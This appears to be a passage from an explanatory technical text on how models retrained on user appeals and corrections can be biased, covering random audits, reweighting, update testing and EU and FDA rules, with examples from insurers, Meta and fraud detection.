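An organisation can also try to predict appeals on purpose. The best-documented discussion of this took place at UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Medicare Advantage is a private alternative to the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, and its insurers often require approval before a patient can move from hospital to a nursing or rehabilitation facility.

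*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes the company's internal emails. On 7 December 2022, a working group discussed how machine learning could identify cases likely to be appealed, so that staff could "take action earlier". According to a summary of the next meeting, on 9 January 2023, patients appealed many denials of this kind of care and often won. The summary ended with a question for the future about whether the company could use machine learning on appealed cases, flag similar ones and work out what in the clinical review might "change the outcome of the appeal".

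These emails show that the idea was under discussion, but not that UnitedHealthcare built such a model or used one to decide anyone's care. The report itself describes the work as exploratory.

The emails are consistent with two views of the group's purpose. A company director wrote that the goal was "making the correct decision early in the process", and part of the plan was to collect better clinical information at the start, which would help patients whether or not they were likely to appeal. The subcommittee's staff thought the emails suggested a narrower aim, of getting decisions right mainly where an appeal was likely.

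UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict, an algorithm from its sister company naviHealth, did not decide whether patients could enter a nursing facility. Blumenthal (2025), a follow-up letter from the senator who led the investigation, records that the company consistently denied using AI to make final decisions about care. Neither statement addresses predicting appeals, since a human could make every final decision and still take more care over cases that a model had flagged as likely to be appealed.

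In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, follows a lawsuit over nH Predict that began in November 2023. The lawsuit is not about flagging likely appeals.

Insurers have a real incentive to avoid appeals instead of errors. In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited a federal inspector general's finding that UnitedHealthcare had overturned 99.7% of appealed nursing-facility denials in data from June 2024. People appeal only a small share of Medicare Advantage denials of all types, according to the 2024 report.

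Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100, and the insurer overturns all 100 of those denials. A model that perfectly predicted appeals would let the insurer approve those 100 requests at the outset and report no reversals. Those patients would get care without the delay of an appeal. But if half of the other 900 denials were also wrong, 450 patients would still go without care they were entitled to.

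The report also gives an example of the other approach, making denials harder to overturn. At Humana, another large insurer, a lead medical director backed changes to the templates for decision letters because they would improve the company's ability "to uphold a denial on appeal". People made those changes, but a language model that drafted such letters and learned from appeal outcomes could end up with similar wording.

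### Users who appeal strategically

People can learn from the system too. Suppose group A's users discover that appealing carries no penalty and start contesting every removal. Reviewers now reverse 900 of the 1,000 wrong removals and 400 of the 4,000 right ones. Nearly a third of the reversals are mistaken, up from 8%, but the number of wrong labels in group A falls from 590 to 500 because far fewer wrong removals go uncorrected. The platform has to conduct 5,000 reviews instead of 900.

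Repeated appeals are more harmful. If a new reviewer reviews each appeal and has a 10% chance of reversing a correct removal, a spammer who appeals up to five times has a 41% chance of getting the post restored. The developer should record the whole series as one case, so that the training set doesn't include the successful appeal without the failed ones.

Users may also change what they submit. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study people who adapt to a model that is retrained partly on the model's own decisions, as when students tailor their applications to a college's admissions model. In one example, the training data start with two qualified and two unqualified applicants. Four new applicants then improve their applications. The model accepts all four and labels them qualified, though only three now are. The college also adds two applicants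 labeled by humans, one qualified and one unqualified. Seven of the ten labels are now positive, up from half, and the next model is more lenient.

Under Xie and Zhang's assumptions, the acceptance rate rises every round, while the share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall. If human labels are scarce enough, the model ends up accepting everyone. With one human label for every 20 from the model, acceptance rates approached 100% on several datasets. Xie and Zhang don't model appeals, but uncontested approvals on a moderation platform would also supply labels that come from the model.

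Platforms sometimes respond to strategic complaints by suspending the people who make them. This saves reviewers' time, but it also reduces those users' contest rate to zero, so the model isn't penalized for any later mistakes about them. When groups that rarely appeal start appealing more, the model is penalized for more of its mistakes about them. If group B's users contested removals as often as group A's, moving all 10,000 removals to group B would produce 980 reversals instead of 98, and the shift would no longer look like an improvement.

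### When fewer appeals means fewer errors

Reducing appeals is a reasonable goal because an appeal takes time and may come too late. The senators' 2026 letter cites research that links delays in approving care to measurable harm to patients. Complaints are also informative. Even after the April update, OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down to usually mean that something has gone wrong.

The goal coincides with accuracy when three things stay the same: the mix of cases, the contest rates for each kind of case, and the reviewers' error rates. In the running example, with the same error rate e in both groups, the number of reversals is then:

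55 + 2,420 × e

Fewer reversals can only mean fewer mistakes. The number of reversals never reaches zero, because reviewers would wrongly reverse 55 removals even if the model were perfect.

Small changes outside the model can alter the number of reversals without affecting the model's accuracy. If the platform hides the appeal button and both groups' contest rates halve, reversals halve too. If it instead tells group B's users how to appeal, and they start appealing as often as group A's, reversals rise from 539 to 980, even though the platform is treating its users better.

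The success rate of appeals is a useful second figure. In the table above, it stays at 54.4% when the removals move to group B and falls to 38.6% when the model improves. But it distinguishes the two cases only because users in both groups are five times as likely to contest a wrong removal as a right one. If group B's users contested 2% of right removals instead of 1%, moving all the removals to group B would lower the success rate from 53% to 41% without preventing any mistakes.

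## Random audits and reweighting

Reviewers see only the cases that someone contests, so a model can shift its mistakes towards people who rarely complain. In a random audit, the platform picks some uncontested removals at random, with a probability set in advance, and reviewers examine them as they would an appeal. Every uncontested mistake then has a known chance of being reviewed, whichever group the user belongs to.

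### Auditing the running example

Users don't contest 4,100 of the removals in group A and 4,910 of those in group B. Suppose the platform audits a random 10% of these, or 410 posts from group A and 491 from group B. Each audited post represents itself and nine unreviewed posts, so inverse-probability weighting gives it a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10. Contested removals keep a weight of 1 because reviewers examine all of them.

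| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Contested removals, all reviewed | 900 | 90 |
| Reversed on appeal | 490 | 49 |
| Uncontested removals audited | 410 | 491 |
| Reversed in the audit | 81 | 125.1 |
| Audit reversals × 10 | 810 | 1,251 |
| **All reversals, weighted** | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| **Weighted reversal rate** | 26% | 26% |

The audit figures are averages over many possible draws, which is why group B's figure includes a fraction of a post. Without the audit, recorded reversals were 9.8% of removals in group A and 0.98% in group B. The weighted rates are equal, as they should be, because the model is equally accurate for both groups.

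The developer can now train on the 1,891 reviewed removals, using weights of 1 and 10 in the loss, and leave out the 8,109 unreviewed ones. Some audited posts should stay out of training to help test the new version. After weighting, 500 labels are wrong in each group, compared with 590 in group A and 959 in group B under the simple labelling rule.

### Correcting for reviewer error

The weighted rate of 26% is still above the true error rate of 20% because reviewers make mistakes. Rearranging the earlier formula for the observed reversal rate gives:

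p = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b) = (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20

This corrects the rate but doesn't identify the mistaken reversals. To use the correction in training, the developer can replace each review result R with:

corrected label = (R − b) / (1 − a − b)

An upheld removal then has a label of 1.125, and a reversed one has a label of −0.125. Neither is a valid probability, but their weighted average is 0.80, the true share of removed posts that break the rules. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average label, so it can use these labels.

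The result depends on accurate estimates of a and b. If reviewers actually reverse 15% of right removals and the developer assumes 10%, the estimated error rate is 25%. A difference in reviewers' error rates between groups does more harm. Suppose reviewers misread group B's dialect and uphold 40% of its wrong removals. The weighted reversal rate for group B falls to 20%, and the formula gives an estimated error rate of 12.5%, so the model again looks better for group B than for group A.

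Small errors in a matter even more when mistakes are rare. If 2% of removals are wrong and a is 8%, reviewers reverse 9.6% of removals, and a developer who assumes a is 10% gets an estimate of the share of wrong removals that is slightly below zero. To measure a and b separately for each group, the platform can send a random part of the audit to several reviewers for blind review.

### Small audit probabilities

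A smaller audit takes less review time, but each reversal represents more posts. With a 1% audit, one extra reversal among group B's 49 audited posts raises the group's estimated error rate by 2.5 percentage points. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the corrected rates and review times based again on five minutes per review.

| Audit rate | Weight | Posts audited | Margin, group A | Margin, group B | Hours |
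|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90 | ±12.5 points | ±15.0 points | 8 |
| 5% | 20 | 451 | ±5.6 points | ±6.7 points | 38 |
| 10% | 10 | 901 | ±4.0 points | ±4.7 points | 75 |
| 20% | 5 | 1,802 | ±2.8 points | ±3.3 points | 150 |

Large weights also make training less stable. With a 1% audit, 41 posts account for 4,100 of group A's total weight of 5,000. Effective sample size, a common measure of how much information a weighted sample contains, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Group A's 941 reviewed posts have an effective sample size of 61. With a 10% audit, the group has 1,310 reviewed posts and an effective sample size of 597.

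Developers can cap the weights, for example at 20. This makes the results steadier, but with a 1% audit, a cap of 20 would count uncontested posts at only a fifth of their true number. Developers can also vary the audit rate, checking more of the posts the model was unsure about. Weighting still works as long as every post has a known chance of review above zero.

### The doubly robust estimator

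Predictions can reduce the variance without giving up the protection of a random audit. The doubly robust estimator of the reversal rate is:

(1/n) × Σ [m(Xᵢ) + (Aᵢ / πᵢ) × (Zᵢ − m(Xᵢ))]

The sum runs over all n removals. For removal i, m(Xᵢ) is a predicted probability that a reviewer would reverse it, Aᵢ is 1 if a reviewer examined it and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that a reviewer would examine it. Zᵢ is 1 if the reviewer reversed the removal and 0 if the reviewer upheld it.

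A removed post with a prediction of 0.2 and a 10% chance of an audit contributes 0.2 if nobody audits it, and 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2 if an auditor reverses the removal. If a reviewer would reverse the removal, the average contribution is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 1, which is correct. The same calculation gives 0 for a removal that a reviewer would uphold.

Like the three-gate estimator for card payments, this one can tolerate either wrong predictions or wrong probabilities, hence the name. With payments, the developer must estimate the probabilities, but in a random audit the platform sets them, so poor predictions do not bias the result.

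For example, a predictor trained only on contested removals would put the reversal rate for group A's uncontested removals at 54.4%, or 2,230 posts. In the audit, reviewers reverse 81 of 410 removals, not the predicted 223. Multiplying the difference of 142 by 10 gives 1,420, and subtracting that from 2,230 gives the correct total, 810.

Halving the predictions' average squared error improves the estimate's precision about as much as doubling the size of a small audit. The developer should train the predictor on other cases, such as last month's audit, because a predictor fitted to the same reviews will seem more accurate than it is. The expression in square brackets can also serve as a training label, with R in place of Z and m predicting R, so that unaudited posts contribute too.

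### Weighting compared with prediction alone

In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) compared two ways to estimate recall, the share of truly positive cases that the model flags. One uses weighting, and the other fills in each missing label with a predicted probability. In their simulated streams, cases the model approved always received a true label, while flagged cases received one only if a 10% random audit selected them.

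Without reweighting, recall calculated from the labelled cases looks far too low. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 frauds. All 20 missed frauds get labels, but the audit labels only 8 of the flagged ones, so recall appears to be 8 out of 28, or 29%. Counting each audited fraud ten times gives the correct figure of 80%.

| Method, over 200 simulated runs | Average error in recall | Standard deviation |
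|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases only | −0.434 | 0.062 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | −0.030 | 0.141 |
| Calibrated predictions for missing labels | +0.013 | 0.025 |

Weighting removed nearly all of the bias, but its results varied more than five times as much as those of the prediction method.

In another simulation, the audit covered 30% of flagged positive cases and 5% of flagged negative ones. Weights based on these true probabilities still worked, with an average error of −0.006. Weights that ignored the difference made the recall estimate 0.227 too high. A real audit could go wrong in the same way if staff draw a random sample and then skip the cases that look harmless. The developer usually wouldn't be able to correct the weights afterwards, because calculating the audit rates for positive and negative cases would require labels for the skipped cases.

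Weighting did much better against the prediction method on real data with simulated audits. Prati and de Faria used one dataset of card payments and one of network attacks. When they counted all past cases equally, weighting's average error in recall stayed within 0.005 on both. The prediction method did as well for recall on the network data, but it underestimated recall on card payments by 0.14 when labels arrived late. It also underestimated specificity on the network data by about 0.07. In one run the researchers examined, the method estimated that 86% of unlabelled flagged cases were attacks, when the true figure was 96%.

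Weighting did badly on card payments when Prati and de Faria gave recent cases more weight. The estimate was then based on the equivalent of fewer than two frauds, and estimated recall was 0.29 too low on average. They measured models without retraining them on the reweighted labels and did not test the doubly robust estimator.

### Old audits and current risk

Fraud labels take time to arrive, so an audit measures past risk. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that such audits cannot by themselves establish the current risk. Two worlds could have identical records up to now, even if every payment the system approves today is genuine in the first and fraudulent in the second. Today's labels haven't arrived in either world, so any procedure makes the same decision in both. If it guarantees that less than 2% of today's approvals are fraudulent, that guarantee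 is false in the second world.

A company therefore needs an assumption about how fast risk can change. Deng's framework authorises automatic approval for a range of scores only if:

upper bound on past error rate + L × average age of the labels ≤ risk limit

The upper bound comes from random audits and allows for sampling error. L is the largest increase in the error rate per period that the company considers plausible. The company must choose L before seeing the audit results.

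In one example using online payments data, auditors had found 85 frauds in 6,643 audited payments, and the labels were 15 days old on average. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. With L set to zero, the system could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments automatically. Analysts had to review the other 490 and audit 308 of the automatic approvals, so they checked 24.4% of all payments. Fraud later turned up in 1.48% of the automatic approvals. If the company had allowed for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day, the bound plus this allowance would have exceeded 2%, and the framework would not have authorised that range of scores.

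The next table gives average results for three datasets. In the last column, the error rate is allowed to rise by 2.5% of the risk limit each period, which is 0.05 percentage points a day for online payments.

| Dataset | Audit rate | Automated, assuming no change | Total reviewed | Automated, allowing for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| Card payments (ULB-Worldline) | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
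| Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because analysts audit some automated cases. A period is a day for online payments, an hour for card payments and one of the dataset's own time steps for bitcoin, so the datasets can't be ranked by the last column. That column still shows how much the high automation figures depend on assuming that nothing has changed.

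Auditing more cases can reduce the total number that analysts review. In a comparison of audit rates for online payments, analysts reviewed 27.0% of cases with a 5% audit, 23.2% with a 10% audit and 37.6% with a 30% audit. A small audit provides too little evidence to automate much, and a large one uses up the time that automation saves. Delayed labels also reduce automation. On the bitcoin data with a 20% audit, the automated share fell from 75.3% with immediate labels to 42.4% with a delay of seven periods.

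A lower risk limit requires a larger audit. Deng gives a formula for the smallest audit that could support a given limit if auditors found no errors. At 95% confidence, a limit of 2% takes 149 audited cases and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. If the company reserves half of the 2% limit for changes since the audit, it needs 299 cases. Deng simulated the audits and delays on historical data, so the workload figures don't come from a working fraud team.

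### Letting confidence guide the audit

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, concentrate audits on decisions that are more likely to be wrong. They audit every decision with a confidence score below a threshold and spot-check the others with a small probability γ. Each error that an auditor finds moves the threshold by:

η × (1 − π − α) / π

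Here π is the probability that the decision was audited, which is 1 below the threshold and γ above it. α is the share of errors that the user is willing to leave unaudited, and η sets the size of each step. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.1η. An error found by a random audit above the threshold raises it by 17η, because that error represents 20 errors, about 19 of which nobody caught.

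Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape auditing differs from the target α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) / n, where n is the expected number of errors. With η and γ both at 0.05 and 2,000 expected errors, the difference is at most two percentage points. The bound holds even if the confidence scores are poor, although poor scores lead to more audits. In tests that included screening chatbot answers for harmful content, the method and its refinements needed fewer audits than random selection and mostly kept the share of escaped errors close to α.

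The reviews from this method can also go into a training set, with a weight of 1 for decisions below the threshold and 20 for spot checks. But the proof assumes that the auditor is always right, which isn't true of people who review appeals. The proof also covers only the total share of escaped errors, not the share in each group. If the model is overconfident about group B's posts, most of the errors that escape could still be in group B.

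### Dropping suspect cases

A developer who can't pay for audits can instead delete the labels most likely to be wrong. Adam and colleagues compared three ways to do this in the intensive-care simulations described earlier, where false alarms could become recorded deaths. The first dropped every new patient whom the model had flagged. The second dropped recorded positives at random until their share returned to its earlier level. The third dropped the flagged patients with the lowest scores, assuming these were the most likely to be false alarms.

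Dropping every flagged patient worked best, and random dropping was nearly as good. Dropping low-scoring patients did worse than random dropping, perhaps because the model's scores were too unreliable to identify the false labels. The ranking was the same whether the model started with a false positive rate of 20% or 5%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, dropping all 260 whom the model flags leaves 740 with correct labels. Only 20 of these (2.7%) are positive, and they are the ones the model missed. For patients like those the current model flags, the next version has to rely on the original training data, which may become outdated. Dropping patients at random keeps 100 recorded positives, but about 59 of them are false.

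### What the Oversight Board asked of Meta

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms on Instagram as part of an awareness campaign. A classifier removed the post for nudity, although the rules allowed nudity for this purpose. The user appealed, but according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook (now Meta) noticed the mistake only after the Board took up the case.

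In January 2021 the Oversight Board ruled that automated removals should be subject to an internal audit as well as human appeals. It asked the company to keep checking "a statistically representative sample of automated content removal decisions" and to reverse and learn from any mistakes. The quoted wording is from *Breast Self-Exam*, the Board's later decision about a similar post.

Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* gives the company's February 2021 reply to six recommendations, but doesn't list the audit among them. Meta promised to collect more training examples and to use more human review where its automation was less certain. It also said it typically automates removals only when the system is at least as accurate as its reviewers. The Oversight Board's tracking table rates the response to the audit recommendation "Not Comprehensive" and notes that Meta had merged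 the audit into the recommendation on detecting text in images. In *Breast Self-Exam*, the Board records that Meta described the audit as work it already does but published nothing to demonstrate this.

Meta improved its detection of breast cancer content. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send to human review an additional 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. This helped the users concerned, but Meta chose the posts because they appeared to be about breast cancer, so they can't be used to estimate how often its nudity removals are wrong in general.

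Meta continued to make some mistakes. Its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns fifteen more awareness posts that the company removed and then reconsidered after the Board raised them. Because these fifteen cases weren't a random sample, they don't show whether such mistakes had become more or less common. Meta may well audit random samples internally, but outsiders can't check the results.

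### Cost, delay and exposure

The 10% audit in the running example takes 75 hours a month, nearly as long as the 83 hours that reviewers spend on appeals. But the precision of an audit depends mainly on the number of posts checked, not the share of removals. About 900 audited posts would give similar margins of error for a platform that removed ten million posts with the same mix of cases. Audits take more hours when the platform wants a separate estimate for each combination of language and rule. With 50 languages and 20 rules, there are 1,000 combinations, and auditing 400 posts for each would take more than 33,000 hours.

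Delay is less of a problem for moderation than for fraud, because a reviewer can judge a removed post the next day. But some posts may no longer be available. If the platform can't retrieve a third of the sampled posts, the actual chance of review is below 10%, and it may be lowest for users who deleted their accounts. The developer should record these posts as missing and not quietly replace them with others.

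A random audit also exposes reviewers to more harmful material than appeals do. In the running example, 756 of the 901 audited posts break the rules, compared with 440 of the 990 appealed ones. For graphic violence or sexual abuse, the platform could lower the audit rate to 1% and raise the weight to 100. This would make the estimate for that category less precise, but excluding it from the audit would leave the platform with no estimate.

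In medicine, random review is much easier to justify than random treatment. Adam and colleagues reject adding randomness to a model's decisions because similar patients might receive different predictions and clinicians would stop trusting the model. Patients could also receive worse care by chance, which is hard to defend outside a trial they have agreed to. A random audit affects only whose records a second clinician reads, and the patient benefits if that clinician finds a mistake in time.

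But the second clinician can judge only from the records, which may show that the model misread a scan but not whether a patient who received only palliative care would have survived with treatment. For those patients, a hospital can use experts' estimates as training labels, as Shen and colleagues did for cardiac arrest.

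## Testing and approving an update

A developer who has retrained a model on corrections has to decide whether to replace the old version with the new one. The usual test is to run both versions on cases that neither was trained on and keep the one that agrees more often with the labels. If those labels are also corrections, the test can favour the worse version.

### When the test labels are corrections

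Suppose the platform in the running example uses a month of the old model's removals as a test set. The table compares the old model with three better versions. The correction labels follow the simple rule, which treats an uncontested removal as a violation. The last column uses labels for the same posts from a reviewer who can't see the model's decision and is wrong 10% of the time.

| Version | True accuracy | Agreement with correction labels | Agreement with blind review |
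|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, which removes every post again | 80% | 94.6% | 74% |
| Corrects every mistake about group A | 90% | 93.6% | 82% |
| Corrects every mistake about group B | 90% | 85.5% | 82% |
| Corrects every mistake | 100% | 84.5% | 90% |

The old model scores highest against the correction labels, and the perfect model scores lowest. The perfect model's decisions differ from 1,549 of the labels, and all of those labels are wrong. Correcting the old model's mistakes about group B lowers the score far more than correcting its mistakes about group A, because group B's users rarely appealed, so most of the mistakes about them became labels.

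Blind review ranks the versions correctly even though the reviewer makes mistakes, but the ranking can reverse if reviewers see the platform's decisions. Suppose they know that the platform removed each post and uphold 60% of the wrong removals, about the rate at which readers in Taib and colleagues' study overlooked cancers that the AI had missed. The old model would then score 84% and the perfect version 80%.

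### Building an independent test set

The test set should be a random sample of all decisions, including posts that the model left up. Otherwise a version could score well by removing fewer posts, because the test would not count the violations it missed. Part of the monthly random audit can serve as the test set if the developer keeps that part out of training.

Copies of the same picture shouldn't appear in both training and test data, and the test cases should be more recent than the training cases. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026), a paper on approving updates, calls breaking the first rule group leakage and breaking the second temporal leakage. The paper cites an earlier survey that found some form of leakage in 294 machine-learning papers across 17 fields.

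Reviewers can save time by labeling only the cases on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the new version would leave up 800 of the 10,000 removed posts, and reviewers check a random 200 of those 800. If 70% of the sample is acceptable, the new version corrects about 560 mistakes and makes about 240 new ones, a net gain of 3.2 percentage points in accuracy. This method measures the difference between the versions but not how often either is wrong.

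Even with good labels, a small gain may be luck. If a developer tries many candidates and picks the one that scores best, its score is probably too high. Sunaryono tested the common rule of accepting any update that does better on validation data, then scored the accepted updates on data held back from the start. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model. This share was 38% to 64% for updates with validation gains of half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% for those with gains above two points.

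Sunaryono's alternative splits the labelled data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. It then resamples the results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if the gain exceeds a minimum in about 95% of the resamples. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%, though such a strict rule will also reject some small but real gains. The method guards against chance results but doesn't correct for biased labels, so with the correction labels in the table above, it would keep the old model with high confidence.

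### Results by group and by contest rate

An update can improve a model overall while making it much worse for some people. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) used 78,475 emergency department visits to compare two ways of updating a model that predicts which patients the hospital will admit. One version was retrained on the original inputs. The other also used laboratory results, which only some patients had three hours after arrival.

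Each version put the 20% of patients with the highest scores on an alert list. The version that used laboratory results flagged more of the admitted patients overall. But among admitted patients who had no results yet, it flagged only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for ordinary retraining. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. Using separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results recovered most or all of the loss, with almost no downside.

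The platform in the running example should likewise measure errors separately for groups A and B. If the platform doesn't know which group a user belongs to, the developer can train a second model to predict whether a user will contest a removal, then sort the independently labelled test cases by predicted contest rate. A version that corrects only group A's mistakes would have an error rate near zero where appeals are common and 20% where they are rare. That pattern would suggest that retraining reduced appeals more than errors.

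### Comparison with a frozen version

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. If every monthly update lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, each loss may be too small to detect, but the losses add up to six points after a year. To catch the decline, the developer can keep an earlier version unchanged and run it on every new test set. A version from before deployment is especially useful because its decisions couldn't have affected its training labels. That version may do worse than newer ones for legitimate reasons, such as a change in the rules, so the comparison needs current labels.

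Many teams would struggle to make this comparison. *Zeno* (2023), which presents a tool for testing models, draws on interviews with 18 practitioners. All of them update their models, but their records of past performance were often scattered across different tools or lost.

### When updates break cases that used to work

Two versions with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, measured this with two scores:

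trust compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

error compatibility = cases both versions get wrong / cases the new version gets wrong

Researchers first trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Both models averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second got 5.5% of the first one's correct cases wrong. About 22% of the second model's errors were new.

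Mislabelled training data made the problem worse. In a simulated update, the researchers retrained a character-recognition model on five times as much data, but swapped some labels between similar characters, such as the digit 0 and the letter o. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. A company using the model to look for fake names such as "G00gle" on receipts would have missed more of them after the update. The models were small by current standards, but correction labels can also have errors concentrated in one kind of input, such as text in one dialect.

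Compatibility scores also depend on the test labels. In the running example, the perfect version gets only 84% of the old model's "correct" cases right when both are scored against the correction labels, but 100% when both are scored against the true labels. A developer who required high compatibility on correction labels would preserve the old model's uncontested mistakes.

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) followed a clinical model through repeated updates, using four datasets with about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours. The labels came from glucose monitors, so the results do not involve clinicians' corrections.

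The researchers split each dataset into six batches by date and compared four ways of updating a logistic regression model. The last four columns show the percentage-point gap between two groups in the share of high-risk weeks the model caught.

| Training data | AUC | Sex | Age | Carer's education | Household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch only, no updates | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
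| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Updating the model clearly helped if the developer kept older data. Bilionis and colleagues write that training on the latest batch alone consistently widened the gaps between groups, but in their averages that method had the smallest gap between the sexes.

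Up to 7% of predictions changed from one version to the next. A person's predictions counted as unstable if they changed in more than 20% of comparisons between consecutive versions. This applied to 5.4% of people from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones, and to 5.2% of girls and women and 4.2% of boys and men. Each dataset had only 99 to 181 people, so these differences amount to a few patients. A changed prediction may be a correction, so the rate measures how much an update disrupts users, not how much it harms them.

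### Silent trials

Before release, a hospital can run the new version in a silent trial to look for missing inputs, software faults and an unmanageable number of alerts. The trial can't reveal a feedback loop, because clinicians don't see the output and so can't act on it.

The old version may also still be in use during the trial, in which case its outputs affect the labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the old model caught 80 of the 100 true positives, and 144 of its false alarms were recorded as positives. Suppose the new version catches the same 80 patients but raises only half of the old model's false alarms. The old model then appears to catch 224 of the 244 recorded positives (92%), and the new one about 152 (62%). The new version is better but scores lower because it doesn't repeat false alarms that were recorded as positives.

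Adam and colleagues suggest simulating the feedback loop before release. The developer sets aside part of the validation data, changes its labels as the deployed model might, and retrains over several rounds. They recommend choosing the threshold with the best average performance over all the rounds, rather than the one that works best at the start. If there is too little data for this, they advise using the threshold with the lowest false positive rate that clinicians find acceptable. On the intensive-care data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score gave a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, led to a better average AUC in later years. Adam and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a false label.

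### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a growing share of cases goes to the new version while the old one handles the rest. A hospital could choose at random which wards switch first and then compare patients' outcomes. The wards with the new version should have more deaths if false alarms are leading to palliative care for patients who could have survived, and fewer if the alerts are helping doctors save patients. But a hospital may have too few wards to detect a small effect.

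The first stage of a release mainly catches large failures. If the platform in the running example uses the new version for 5% of its users, that version will remove about 500 posts a month. Suppose its error rate is 25% and the old version's is 20%. Even if reviewers check all 500 posts and 500 of the old version's removals, their estimate of that five-point difference will have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. With 2,000 posts from each version, the margin falls to about 3.5 points.

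Before release, the developer should decide what would trigger a rollback, such as a rise of five percentage points in any group's error rate. Rolling back also requires the old threshold and input-preparation software, since the old model may not work properly without them. Rolling back doesn't undo the new model's effect on the data, so the developer has to find the affected labels and review or exclude them.

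Overrides from the first weeks after an update also need caution, because some may reflect users adjusting to the new version rather than mistakes it made. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites evidence that an update can upset users' sense of when to trust a model, and that users and the model together then perform worse until the users adjust.

### Rules in the EU and the United States

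Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must remove the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs, or keep that risk as low as they can, and must address any such loops with appropriate measures. The paragraph doesn't specify a test, an acceptable error rate or a method such as random audits. It also doesn't specify whether a model that stays fixed between monthly updates "continues to learn".

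This requirement did not yet apply in December 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, includes medical devices among these products. The earlier date applies to uses such as education, employment and law enforcement, but not to the moderation of social media posts.

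Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended provision doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant change.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including AI software. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates. Changes covered by the plan don't need a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. The December 2024 version describes its recommendations as nonbinding.

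According to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025), the plan for retraining should cover data management, retraining practices, performance evaluation and update procedures. A manufacturer that wanted to retrain on overrides would therefore have to explain where the labels come from and how it would test the retrained model. The manufacturer proposes the methods, and the FDA reviews them.

Few companies have reported such updates. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) examined 101 updated AI devices and found that companies had reported retraining on new data for only six. They disclosed how much data they had used for three of the six. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most manufacturers of AI devices still don't use change control plans.

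The platform's appeals fall under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which already applies. Platforms, apart from small companies, must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They must handle complaints diligently and reverse unjustified decisions without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform can't rely on automation alone. Article 20 doesn't mention retraining or any other way of learning from reversals, so under it a platform could restore the post and leave the model unchanged.

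### Continuous or batch updating

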